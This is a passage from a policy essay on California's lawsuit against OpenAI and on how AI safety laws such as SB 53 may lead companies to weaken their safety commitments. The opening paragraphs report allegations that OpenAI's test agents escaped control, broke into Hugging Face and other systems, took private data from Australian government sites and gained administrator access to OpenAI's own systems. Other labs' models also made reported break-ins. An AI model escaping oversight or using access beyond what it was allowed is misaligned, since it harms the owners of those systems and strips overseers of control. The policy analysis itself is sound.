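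The state's first claim is largely about honesty. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that it deliberately left out or removed protections it builds into released models. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. The second claim is that unsafe testing endangers the public and that this danger outweighs the tests' value.

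The allegations extend beyond Hugging Face. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained private data from Australian government websites in June and that, in a separate incident, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

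OpenAI disputes the allegations. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. TheWrap reports that OpenAI announced its agreements with outside evaluators on the day the state sued. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models, which supports Pusateri's point about other labs but does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its precautions. No court had ruled on the claims when the case was reported.

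The state may have had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused no harm on that scale. The Unfair Competition Law applies to misleading claims wherever a company makes them. California is asking the court to order changes to how OpenAI works and to take any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

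The penalties are harder to compare because the total depends on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. If the court counted 80 incidents against the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each customer who relied on a misleading statement, and there were a million of them, the total would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. An order to stop certain tests could cost OpenAI more than either amount, because it would delay new models.

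The case also shows the limits of what a government can find out. The promises concerned OpenAI's internal tests, which outsiders could not see. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it, days later. Whistleblowers and incident reports help little when nobody inside the company has noticed the problem. The attorney general says his subpoenas produced little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the allegations are true, OpenAI broke promises that were hard to check, as the two-factor hypothesis predicts. But the public learned of this only because the agents attacked a company that noticed, so the case has the same selection bias as a leak.

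### Reasons to promise less

If a state can fine a company for breaking its own promises, the company has a reason to make fewer of them. A small fine can also lead it to weaken the wording of its promises without improving its conduct. A fine of $1 million is tiny compared with the cost of keeping an expensive promise, but large compared with the cost of changing "will" to "may". If a company thinks there is a 30% chance that it will break a promise and pay the $1 million maximum, its expected fine is $300,000. That is too little to make it delay a flagship model, but easily enough to justify paying a lawyer to make the promise vaguer.

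Anthropic provides the best evidence that this has happened. It endorsed SB 53 and, shortly before the law took effect, published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner than the policy. It defines levels of risk but does not bind Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. The more detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, and breaking them would not violate SB 53 if the state accepts the compliance document as the framework the law requires.

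Anthropic's handling of revisions to the document also met the law's requirements but gave outsiders little help. Zhu found that Anthropic promises in the document to publish a list of changes and justifications within thirty days of any material update, in wording that follows the statute almost exactly. The list describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the texts of the first three, so readers cannot check the company's account of what it changed.

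xAI may be another example, because it loosened its framework at the end of December 2025, days before the law took effect. The timing is suggestive, but xAI had already exceeded its own limit on dishonesty that August and had a reason to loosen the rule without any new law.

Other evidence counts against this effect. Companies were already hedging their frameworks before SB 53 came into force, so the law did not start the practice. Meta added dozens of commitments to its framework in April 2026, when it could already be fined for breaking them, though some may be weak. Anthropic withdrew its implied pause in February, but this is not good evidence for the effect, because the company already had a separate compliance document and gave other reasons for the change.

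Keeping binding and voluntary commitments in separate documents may do some good. If everything a company published were legally binding, its lawyers would probably want to remove the most ambitious parts. In a voluntary policy, safety staff can set goals that the company may miss. But readers may mistake the voluntary policy for the binding document.

California's suit makes this arrangement riskier for companies because the Unfair Competition Law covers more than official frameworks. Digital Compliance Bureau warns that a regulator could compare a company's marketing claims and security web pages with its internal records. The allegation that OpenAI violated its internal policies may also make companies wary of writing strict ones, since a prosecutor can use them as evidence. Still, the suit is mostly about how OpenAI described its existing practices. A company can avoid that liability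 by describing its practices accurately, which is better than saying nothing. It would face less legal risk over a promise it made sincerely and later withdrew publicly.

### Minimum standards

A legal minimum would reduce what a company gains by promising less, because it would have to meet the minimum whatever it promised. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to toughen the law, which it had previously opposed. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company as saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". Because the law also binds OpenAI's large competitors, OpenAI would lose less of its lead under a stricter version than by making an equally strict promise of its own.

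Gallagher argues that audits alone would not be enough. She writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to follow. She would rather have an independent body write the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American company accounts under a federal regulator's supervision. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in which the government would set the results it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

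The main objection is that nobody yet knows what the standards should be. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is a strength because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to identify the best methods. Anthropic's trouble with its biological tests supports his argument, since a law written in 2023 might have required tests that soon stopped being informative. But the argument is stronger against writing technical methods into law than against requiring companies to name a threshold and a consequence for crossing it.

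Zhu proposes a more modest reform that would avoid this problem. Companies would have to list every change to their commitments as well as justify the revision. When Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.1, it made five material changes to 61 commitments. A marked-up copy showed all five, whereas the company's written summaries fully identified only three. Producing such a copy takes minutes. The reform would make it harder for a company to abandon an expensive promise unnoticed, though it would not stop a company from abandoning one.

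Even the existing duties may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal safety framework requirement in their place. A company that expects SB 53 to be overridden has less reason to fear its penalties.
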